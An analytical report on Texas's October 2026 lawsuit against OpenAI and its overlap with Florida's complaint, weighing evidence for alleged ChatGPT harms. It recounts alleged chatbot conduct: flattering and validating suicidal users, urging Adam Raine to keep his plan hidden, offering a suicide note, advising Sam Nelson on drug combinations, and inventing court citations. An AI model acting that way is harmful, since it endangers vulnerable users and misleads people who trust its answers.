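# The harms Texas attributes to ChatGPT in its October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

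## What Texas filed and where its allegations come from

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, answers typed or spoken requests in conversational language. On Friday 23 October 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued several OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, over deaths, dependence and other harms that Paxton attributes to ChatGPT. The state filed the suit in the district court of Collin County (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). Smalley, in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026), calls the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual.

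Texas began the case by filing a petition, the document in which a plaintiff in a Texas civil court states what it alleges and what it wants. A petition contains no findings. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), a detailed account of the petition, appeared the day after the filing, when no court had yet ruled on any of the claims.

Texas pleads two counts. It alleges that OpenAI violated the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's main consumer protection law, by deceptively presenting ChatGPT to Texans as safe and reliable. It also alleges that OpenAI violated the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a law on minors' accounts and data, by failing to check ages properly and failing to give parents the tools the law requires.

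Two more terms recur in the dispute. Safeguards are the training, filters and account rules meant to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of the truth. OpenAI acknowledged some sycophancy in April 2025, when it wrote that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had leaned toward responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes the statement.

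### Five harms and the alleged route to each

In a press release that Klibanoff quotes, Paxton's office alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide, led to the public humiliation of professionals, and eroded users' critical thinking skills. It also says minors became hooked on a program that "fakes human compassion" to gather their data without their parents' supervision.

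If ChatGPT causes these harms, it does so in quite different ways. In the shootings, it allegedly gives information to someone planning violence because its safeguards fail to make it refuse. In the suicides, it allegedly does harm by imitating a caring friend and agreeing with a person in despair. The humiliated professionals are mostly lawyers, and the plausible text ChatGPT generates sometimes includes court decisions that do not exist. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened Florida's own suit against OpenAI and Altman in June, presents this last allegation most fully. It lists lawyers whom courts fined $10,000 in California, $5,000 in New York and $1,000 in Florida.

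Florida claims that people who hand their reading and writing to a chatbot lose critical thinking skills through lack of practice, even if the chatbot's answers are good. It cites studies, including an MIT Media Lab experiment that recorded brain activity during essay writing. The chatbot's human-sounding warmth allegedly keeps minors talking, and weak age checks then let OpenAI collect what they type.

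Some of these harms will be much easier to prove than others. Anyone can check an invented citation in a court file. It is far harder to establish whether a conversation changed what a suicidal or violent person went on to do, and a decline in thinking skills would show up only as a difference between groups of people. The sentence leaves out fatal medical or drug advice, which is odd because that is the harm in the one death that Texas explicitly ties to a Texan.

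### The text that Texas shares with Florida

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, and much of the Texas petition closely follows his complaint. Florida blamed the harms on OpenAI's "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world". The sentence Smalley quotes from the Texas petition replaces "Florida" with "Texas", then lists the same shooters, suicides and addicted minors in the same words. Both documents attribute OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", with "(including Floridians)" in Florida's version and "(including Texans)" in Texas's.

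The legal claims overlap too. At least five of the ten unfair practices that the Florida Attorney General listed also appear in Texas's DTPA count as Bot Mutiny describes it. Three are repeated word for word, including the charge that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Both states also allege that the free version "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". Because products change, Texas will have to show that this description was still accurate in October.

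A shared lawyer probably explains most of this. The Florida complaint lists Ashley Keller among the state's lawyers, and his firm, Keller Postman, announced its role as outside counsel the same day in *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Keller now also represents Texas, alongside the trial lawyer Tony Buzbee. The firm had worked for Texas before, on the biometric-privacy case that Meta settled for $1.4 billion.

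Texas did make changes. It moved a 2015 remark by Altman, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but will produce great companies first, to the top of the complaint. Florida had placed the remark deep in its complaint and cited a web page from June 2015. That was six months before OpenAI announced its founding, so the remark may show something about Altman, but it was not about ChatGPT. Texas put OpenAI's valuation at over $1.4 trillion, up from Florida's figure of over $850 billion. It also added that OpenAI's conduct was "jeopardizing everyone in Texas".

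The two suits differ more in their legal claims. Florida pleaded ten counts: four under its own deceptive practices statute, plus negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Texas sued only under statutes. For children's data, Florida borrowed standards from a federal privacy law covering children under 13, while Texas relies on its own SCOPE Act. Paxton had already sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in the same county under the same two Texas laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. Texas appears to have combined Florida's account of the facts with roughly the same legal claims it made against Snap.

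Lawyers often reuse their own drafting, and repeating an allegation makes it neither more nor less likely to be true. The shared passages therefore count as one piece of evidence, regardless of how many states have made these claims.

Borrowing from Florida's complaint also creates a problem because Florida's lawyers built it around Florida examples: a shooting at Florida State University, the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students, and a Florida appeals judge's worries about invented citations. In a Collin County court, the Florida State shooting can still help Texas argue that ChatGPT is dangerous, or that OpenAI had reason to know it was. But Texas needs examples of Texan users to show that a Texan believed OpenAI's assurances and was harmed as a result.

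### The people Texas names

Bot Mutiny identifies three people in the petition: Sam Nelson, Phoenix Ikner and Jesse Van Rootselaar. A much weaker source, *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), lists Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin among the deaths that Texas recounts. That list comes from an analysis of the 67-page petition that Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT-6, a version of the product in dispute. Florida's complaint discusses Raine and Shamblin, so the Texas petition plausibly does too, but this needs checking against the petition itself.

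In the table, Nelson's age comes from PPC Land, and the date of the Florida State shooting comes from Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). For Raine and Shamblin, the fourth column shows the source that Florida cites.

| Person | Place and year | Outcome, as alleged | Source cited | Tie to Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson, 19 | 2025 | Died after ChatGPT advised him that two substances were safe together | His parents' lawsuit | Yes: Texas calls him a Texas teenager |
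| Phoenix Ikner | Florida State University, April 2025 | Killed two people and injured six after questioning ChatGPT | A lawsuit by a victim's widow | None stated |
| Jesse Van Rootselaar | Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 2026 | Killed nine people, by Texas's count, after long conversations with ChatGPT | Florida cites none for the same claim | None stated |
| Adam Raine, 16 (name needs checking) | 2025 | Died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | Florida cites the lawsuit over his death | None stated |
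| Zane Shamblin, 23 (name needs checking) | 2025 | Died by suicide during a conversation with ChatGPT | Florida cites a CNN report | Florida does not say where he lived |

Nelson's death matters because it gives Texas a local case, if the description of him as a Texan is correct. Where Shamblin lived would matter for the same reason, but Florida's lawyers had little cause to record it. Florida's complaint names many other people, including Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide, and Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Bot Mutiny does not mention either man in its account of the Texas petition, so for now those allegations can be attributed only to Florida.

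Almost none of this is first-hand. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but did not witness. For Nelson, Florida cites a news article about his parents' lawsuit, which puts the complaint two steps away from the chat. The Raine allegations are closer to the evidence, because Florida takes its quotations from numbered paragraphs of the lawsuit over his death. Such quotations are more useful than a summary because OpenAI can compare them with its own records and object if they are wrong or misleadingly cut.

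The evidence on Ikner may go beyond the widow's complaint, which Texas relies on. The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that state prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chat logs and then opened a criminal investigation. The allegation about Van Rootselaar has the least support. Florida states in a single unsourced sentence that the killings followed extensive conversations with ChatGPT, and Texas asserts the same. That claim covers only the order of events, not what Van Rootselaar asked or what ChatGPT answered.

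According to Bot Mutiny, the petition also cites research by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, which found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The figure covers chatbots in general. It supports the idea that many young people are exposed to the risk, but it is weak evidence of how many of them ChatGPT has harmed.

### What Texas wants, and the other suits

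Texas has asked for a jury trial and more than $1,000,000 in monetary relief. It wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, disgorgement (an order to give up assets) and attorneys' fees.

The injunction would matter more to OpenAI than the initial sum Texas is seeking. Texas wants the court to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from releasing any new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the safeguards and agreed to the release. Smalley reports that Texas also wants the chatbot to stop giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence. Florida asked that OpenAI get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13 and stop making misleading safety claims, but it did not seek a ban on minors or a requirement that new models be approved.

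A ban on minors is more relevant to the SCOPE Act count than to the deaths. Nelson was 19 and Shamblin 23, so it would not have applied to either of them. Raine was 16, but Florida's complaint does not connect him to Texas. If ChatGPT did contribute to the deaths of Nelson and Shamblin, the remedies relevant to cases like theirs are the review of new models and the limits on what the chatbot may tell users of any age.

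By the time Texas filed, at least nine other states had sued OpenAI over similar harms, starting with Florida. On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued separately in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for different ages. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman, in federal court in San Francisco, over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

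In OpenAI's public reply to Texas, a spokesperson told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and build additional safeguards, and that it wants to work with Texas and other states on rules for "the entire AI industry - not just one company". The statement did not mention any of the people in the petition.

Courts may test some of the underlying claims sooner in private lawsuits. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court approved a team of lead lawyers for a coordinated group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT guided people to kill or harm themselves.

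## Encouragement of suicide and self-harm

Texas alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the petition. "Promotes" could cover giving a suicidal person practical information, approving of the plan, talking the person out of telling anyone, or continuing to chat when a friend would have called for help. Families who have sued OpenAI allege all of these.

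Florida's complaint describes three such deaths, those of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking. Texas also cites Raine and Shamblin, if Hetzscholdt's list is right. The allegations about Enneking come from Florida and his family.

### Adam Raine

Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the suit by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, traces his use of ChatGPT over about seven months and quotes many of his chats.

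Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, asking about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs in September 2024. In October he asked about California's rules for teenage drivers. He also asked which degree would get him into medical school. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT praised his curiosity throughout and kept offering to continue, which led him to use it for more and more of his life. Many teenagers probably have similar chat histories up to this point.

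In late autumn he began telling ChatGPT that he was lonely and anxious, and that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT replied that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to help him think of ways to remember them. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it named the schools of philosophy that agree and asked what still mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family.

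The lawyers fault ChatGPT for not suggesting a mental health professional when he first opened up. Individually, though, these replies are close to what a sympathetic adult might have said, and the family's case depends on what they led to.

The next replies are harder to defend. When Raine wrote that he found it calming to know he could kill himself, ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and claimed that it had seen everything and was still his friend. That reply went well beyond sympathy by ranking a chatbot above a brother who might have noticed that something was wrong.

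The lawyers allege that ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with Raine in January 2025 and gave him technical details. It continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something out in his room so somebody would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

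Five days before his death, he said he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him this did not mean he owed them survival, then offered to draft a suicide note. In his last conversation with ChatGPT, a few hours before his mother found him, he asked about the preparations he had made. ChatGPT allegedly assessed them and offered improvements.

The exchange about being found is probably the worst of these for OpenAI. If the lawyers have quoted it fairly, Raine described a way in which someone might save him, and ChatGPT argued against it. Where ChatGPT gave technical information, OpenAI can argue that it added little, because a person could find that information elsewhere.

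Florida's account is sometimes less precise than the family's. The Florida Attorney General states that ChatGPT wrote Raine's suicide note, while the family's lawyers, in their opening summary, allege only that it offered to write a first draft. Florida also uses an ellipsis to join two remarks that the lawyers report in separate places. If Texas copied these passages, its lawsuit contains the same imprecision, which OpenAI can show from its logs.

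### Why the safeguards did not end the conversation

The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT kept going because OpenAI had twice relaxed its instructions on self-harm. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it was supposed to refuse outright. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule, telling the model to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". It also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

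According to Edelson PC, Raine's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

Paxton's office alleges that OpenAI pursued wealth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT", in a press release quoted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). The two rule changes are the most concrete support for this in the Raine case, because they are dated decisions on this subject. They show that OpenAI had thought about suicidal users. The lawyers infer that it put engagement ahead of those users' safety, but other readings of its motives are possible. A person in crisis who gets a flat refusal may simply close the window. Listening without helping the person to die is roughly what we ask of a crisis-line volunteer, although the volunteer has a supervisor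 and a procedure for emergencies.

The rise in messages after the February change is weaker evidence than it looks, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse would also have written more, and more darkly, under the old rules. A better test would compare many users before and after 12 February, but only OpenAI has the records to do that.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content, as Watwe reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in the post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

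Safeguards could plausibly weaken during a long conversation because a language model generates each reply from the text already in it. After hundreds of intimate and despairing messages, their tone influences the next reply and works against the caution the model learned in training. GPT-4o also had a memory feature that carried personal details from one chat to the next. People who talk to a chatbot for hours about wanting to die most need the safeguards to work.

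### Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking

Shamblin was 23 when he died on 25 July 2025. Texas Public Radio's *Texas teen's suicide sparks alarms over AI chatbots* (2025) describes him as a graduate of Texas A&M University from a Texas family, and The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025) calls him a Texas man. If the petition cites him, Texas has a second local death in its case, along with Sam Nelson's.

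His parents sued in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of such claims by the law firm McGuireWoods, they allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused both his mental illness and his suicide. The claim is ambitious because proving that ChatGPT made him ill requires evidence of his mental health before the upgrade and how it changed afterwards, which the messages from his last night cannot provide.

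Shamblin repeatedly told ChatGPT that he had the means to kill himself, had left a note and was preparing to die. ChatGPT answered, "I'm not here to stop you", and praised his calm. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (NBC Palm Springs, 2025) reports that CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of his messages and found that ChatGPT offered a crisis hotline number only after more than four hours. CNN's review makes the Shamblin allegations easier to trust than most, because its journalists have no stake in the lawsuit.

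The case also differs in kind from Raine's, since the messages that Florida quotes from Shamblin's chats contain approval and encouragement but no technical help. However, his family's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's web page about the case, *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, that ChatGPT also gave detailed instructions. They describe his parents as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the suit among the coordinated cases.

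Enneking also died in 2025, and his family sued in San Francisco on the same day as the Shamblins. The Florida Attorney General draws on their complaint to allege that ChatGPT insulted him, helped him with practical preparations, and told him it would alert the authorities if he gave it specific and imminent plans, but then did not alert them.

Florida writes that ChatGPT insulted Enneking "readily", which may mean that he asked for the insults. If he did, the failure is the same one that leads chatbots to harm people through flattery. A model that gives users what they want will insult someone who hates himself, just as it will praise someone who wants to hear that he is a genius.

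The allegation that ChatGPT promised to alert the authorities comes from Florida, and nothing so far connects it to the Texas petition. It depends on whether ChatGPT made the statement and whether OpenAI had a procedure to back it up, not on anyone's state of mind. A false statement about what the product will do in an emergency would suit a deceptive practices case very well.

### OpenAI's reply, and two readings of one log

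OpenAI answered the Raine lawsuit in a court filing on 25 November 2025. It called Raine's death a tragedy and argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that Raine told the chatbot he had shown several risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it.

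Florida's allegation that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in the discussions can be true even if OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is also accurate. A single reply can urge the user to call a crisis line and then offer to keep talking, or answer the question. OpenAI can accurately count that reply as a referral, and the family can accurately count it among the replies that kept their son in the conversation.

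The number of referrals also has to be compared with the number of messages. At 300 messages a day, Raine would have sent 3,000 in ten days. If all 100 referrals fell within those ten days, ChatGPT would have made one for every 30 messages. If they were spread over seven months, or came mostly in the winter and thinned out by April, he would have received far fewer when he was in most danger. A court would learn more from when each referral came and what ChatGPT wrote next than from the total.

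Each side also presents the conversations selectively. The lawyers quote the replies that look worst, and a reader cannot tell what was said between them. OpenAI cites a number and invites the court to read the full log. That log should settle much of the dispute, including whether ChatGPT repeated or withdrew its advice to keep the plan secret.

OpenAI's second point is about Raine's health before September 2024, and the only source given for it is what Raine himself typed. His family's lawyers describe a hopeful student who declined over the following months. Medical records and people who knew him would be better evidence on this than a chat history. If he had been suicidal for years, there is an obvious cause of his death other than ChatGPT. But if he told ChatGPT so, OpenAI's system had received a clear warning and still continued the conversation.

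### Tests with invented teenagers

Chat logs from real deaths are limited as evidence because they are not a random sample. Researchers can avoid part of this problem with a simulated-user test, in which they pose as a user and record the chatbot's answers. They know exactly what the chatbot was told, and they can repeat the conversation without endangering anyone. However, the test cannot show how the answers would affect a distressed teenager, because no real teenager receives them.

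The best known of these tests is "Fake Friend", published in August 2025 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online harms. Its researchers posed to ChatGPT as 13-year-olds. According to the Florida Attorney General's summary of the results, ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then a detailed, personalised plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It wrote three suicide notes for one fictional girl, one of them addressed to her parents. The researchers also ran their 60 prompts repeatedly and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful.

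This is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards were unreliable in the summer of 2025. It also lends some support to the reading of the Raine log above, since the warning and the harmful help came in the same conversation. The researchers wrote their prompts to probe for failures and decided what counted as one, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how often teenagers' chats turn harmful. ChatGPT did have some guardrails, since the group counted nearly half of the responses as not harmful, although its chief executive said his first reaction was "there are no guardrails".

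Florida makes worse use of the second test. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, published it in JMIR Mental Health in August 2025 as a study of "AI therapy bots". Clark played troubled teenagers and put six bad ideas to ten chatbots, 60 answers in all. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of them. Florida reports four of the results, in percentages:

| The teenager's idea | Share of chatbots in favour | Number out of ten |
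|---|---|---|
| A depressed girl stays in her bedroom for a month without human contact | 90% | 9 |
| Dropping out of high school | 40% | 4 |
| Dating an older teacher | 30% | 3 |
| "Crossing into eternity" with AI friends | 30% | 3 |

These four rows account for all 19 endorsements in the study, so no chatbot supported either of the other two ideas, which Florida leaves out.

The percentages also pool all ten products, which is a more serious problem for a case against OpenAI. Florida writes that ChatGPT was one of the chatbots but does not report its answers separately. Only the last row concerns suicide. Seven of the ten chatbots did not go along with the idea, and ChatGPT could have been in either group. The study is good evidence that chatbots as a class are too agreeable with unhappy teenagers, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether ChatGPT encourages suicide.

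Another of Florida's examples has the same problem. In a test by the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan, a researcher posed as a girl who was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The chatbot replied that the trip sounded like a fun adventure. Florida uses the exchange to illustrate the dangers of ChatGPT's sycophancy, but identifies the product only as "her AI chatbot".

Florida also cites a Florida Atlantic University survey of teenagers who use AI chatbots, in which 13% reported exposure to suicidal messages and 15% reported that a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The figures depend on what the teenagers remembered and how they understood the questions, and again they cover every chatbot, not just ChatGPT. But they suggest that bad answers also occur outside staged tests.

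All of the simulated conversations above date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. On 8 October 2026, about two weeks before Texas sued, Bot Mutiny reported that Common Sense Media, the children's media nonprofit, had rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. That counts against any claim that OpenAI had fixed its problems with young users by then. But the overall rating covers many risks, so it does not show whether ChatGPT's answers about suicide had improved.

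### OpenAI's own numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure measures how many people bring suicidal plans to ChatGPT, and many of them would have had the same plans without it. It is also an estimate, because OpenAI has to detect these conversations automatically and some users only hint at their plans. Still, it shows that the kind of conversation behind cases like Raine's is not extremely rare. If ChatGPT responded well to 999 out of every 1,000 of these users, it would still respond badly to 1,200 people a week.

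OpenAI published the estimate together with an update to GPT-5, the model that had succeeded GPT-4o. It reported that on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% probably overstates how often ChatGPT fails the 1.2 million suicidal people who use it each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. However, OpenAI also evaluated the model itself, using its own definition of a good answer.

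In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Raine and Shamblin lawsuits, from ChatGPT, so ordinary users in Texas were no longer using it when the state sued. The withdrawal hardly matters for penalties over past conduct. But an injunction governs what OpenAI does next, so Texas needs evidence about the current models, which the deaths of 2025 cannot provide.

OpenAI's other changes mostly concern minors. According to Radio Royal's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, the company responded to Florida's suit by pointing to a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and to age prediction, a system that guesses from behaviour whether a user is under 18. These measures might have helped Raine, but not Shamblin, who was an adult.

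### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Suppose that 4,000 people die by suicide in Texas each year, a round number slightly below the recent level. Suppose also that a quarter of them used ChatGPT every week. This share is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Finally, suppose that ChatGPT has no effect whatsoever on suicide. There would still be

4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000

suicides a year among the chatbot's Texas users, or nearly three a day. With a share of 10% the answer would be 400, and with 40% it would be 1,600.

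Some of these people would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If one in ten did, then every year 100 Texas families could open a dead relative's account and find a conversation about suicide in it. That would happen in a world where the chatbot had changed nothing. Now let ChatGPT make a difference in one direction or the other:

| Assumed effect on users' risk of suicide | Deaths among users per year | Deaths preceded by a chat about suicide |
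|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT lowers it by 10% | 900 | 90 |
| No effect | 1,000 | 100 |
| ChatGPT raises it by 10% | 1,100 | 110 |

Texas can point to one or two suicides of this kind, perhaps more once the petition is fully checked. Under any row of the table, there would be several times as many. The number of known cases depends on how many families look through the person's account, find a lawyer and decide to sue, and barely on which row is true. The table also leaves out suicides that ChatGPT may have prevented. If it persuaded someone to call a sister or a doctor, that person is alive and has no reason to sue, so no complaint will mention it.

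The state's overall suicide figures would not reveal the answer either. Chance alone moves an annual count of 4,000 by about 63 in a typical year (the square root of the count), and changes in the economy or access to care can move it further. An extra 100 deaths, though terrible, could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

This does not clear ChatGPT in any particular case. So many people talk to chatbots that coincidence can explain why a person who died had been using one, but not why the chatbot advised a boy against letting his family find out. Lawyers for Texas would do better to rely on the content of the logs than on the number of deaths.

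To measure ChatGPT's effect on suicide rates, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or people who happened to get an older model with people who got a newer one at the same time. Either comparison would require linking OpenAI's account records to death certificates. OpenAI holds the account records and Texas holds its residents' death certificates, so a study of Texans would need both sides in the lawsuit to cooperate.

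## Wrong answers that users trusted, including fatal drug advice

Texas's claim that ChatGPT is unreliable concerns people who believed wrong answers. The state alleges that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as dependable, which leads users to trust its confident answers and act on them even when they are wrong. This sequence can explain a death only if every step happened to the person who died.

### What OpenAI promised

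Florida's complaint, which has the fullest list of OpenAI's advertising, describes a 2026 campaign in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnose crop problems. In another campaign, it prices products and writes code for a family tamale business. Social media posts promote it for managing one's healthcare. In August 2025, Altman presented GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". That December, he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that many users had typed in their symptoms, learned which test to ask for and recovered, according to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026).

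Florida alleges that the advertisements never disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI does warn users, in a notice under the message box, that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Altman said on OpenAI's podcast in June 2025 that people trust ChatGPT a great deal for a technology that makes things up. OpenAI can cite the notice and Altman's remark in its defence. Texas can reply that a small notice does little to counter an advertising campaign, and that Altman evidently knew users trusted the product too much.

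The healthcare posts matter most, because a bad planting map costs a farmer money and bad advice about drugs can kill someone.

### Why fluent answers can be false

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, picking up both facts and the way facts are usually phrased. When that text repeats something thousands of times, the likely continuation is usually true. When the subject is rare, such as a minor Texas appeal or a little-studied pair of substances, the model can still produce a sentence that sounds factual, and nothing in the wording shows that it is a guess.

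*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that developers make this worse by how they grade their models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. In an example OpenAI published with the paper, o4-mini got 24% of a set of short factual questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. The usual scoring puts o4-mini slightly ahead, though anyone relying on the answers would be much better off with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

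Web search helps because the model can draw on a page instead of relying on its training, but it can still use a bad page or misreport a good one. Sycophancy causes a different kind of error, in which a model may have the right answer but give a different one because the user would prefer it. This is closer to what seems to have happened to Sam Nelson.

### Sam Nelson

Nelson studied psychology at the University of California, Merced. He died on 31 May 2025, aged 19, in his bedroom in San Jose, California. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave SFGATE 18 months of his chat logs. She and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 12 May 2026.

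In November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would get him high and said he did not want to overdose. Kratom is a plant-based supplement with opioid-like effects, widely sold in the United States. ChatGPT declined to answer and directed him to a health professional. He replied that hopefully he wouldn't overdose, and closed the tab. The parents' complaint includes a similar refusal from April 2024, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026).

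OpenAI launched GPT-4o the following month. The complaint alleges that the company told the new model to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to sound preachy. GPT-4o then began answering the kind of question the older model had refused. By December 2024 it was describing the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. In February 2025 Nelson asked about combining Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with cannabis. In the same exchange, ChatGPT told him this was unsafe and then advised him on how to do it. It later helped him plan his use of cough syrup as a hallucinogen, suggested a playlist, and assured him, "You're doing this right." The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a similar pattern of warnings followed by help when its researchers posed as teenagers asking about drugs.

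Nelson went from sending ChatGPT a few dozen messages per month in early 2023 to about 1,400 per month before his death. His parents' lawyers blame the change in its answers partly on the combination of two features. They allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he had a "severe" substance use disorder. But they say the model could process only a limited stretch of recent conversation, so it no longer had access to its earlier refusals or the reasons it had given him not to take drugs.

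Two weeks before Nelson died, someone who appears to have been a friend used his account to report that Nelson had taken a huge quantity of Xanax. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. The conversation continued for ten hours. By then Nelson had apparently mixed kratom with Xanax, and he asked whether the combination could blur his vision, adding that he did not want to hear about the dangers because he did not want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but reassured him that what he felt was normal and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

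On 30 May Turner-Scott took her son to a clinic, where he got a number to call for a psychiatric appointment. Shortly after midnight he told ChatGPT he had taken kratom and asked whether Xanax would ease the nausea.

Accounts of the reply differ on whether ChatGPT warned him. Florida relies on Futurism's *Not a Doctor*.

| Account | What ChatGPT allegedly told him about the combination |
|---|---|
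| Texas petition, as Bot Mutiny describes it | It was safe |
| Florida Attorney General | It was safe, with no suggestion that it could be deadly |
| Futurism, from the parents' complaint | It could be risky, with no statement that it could be deadly |
| PPC Land, from the parents' complaint | Mixing sedatives with benzodiazepines, the class that includes Xanax, is "how people stop breathing"; later in the chat, Xanax was one of his best moves |
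| SFGATE, from the chat log | It was dangerous, and he should take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol; Xanax was nevertheless part of his "Best Move Right Now" |

The log is the best evidence here, and it does not support the word "safe". It is also hard to reconcile with Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, in which one of the family's lawyers says ChatGPT gave not "even the most basic warning" that the mix could be fatal. OpenAI will certainly quote the log's warnings, but they do not make the answer a good one, because ChatGPT stated the relevant fact about breathing and then recommended the drug anyway, with an amount. According to Gizmodo's *Family sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT's advice led to son's overdose death*, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT never advised the son to get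 urgent medical attention.

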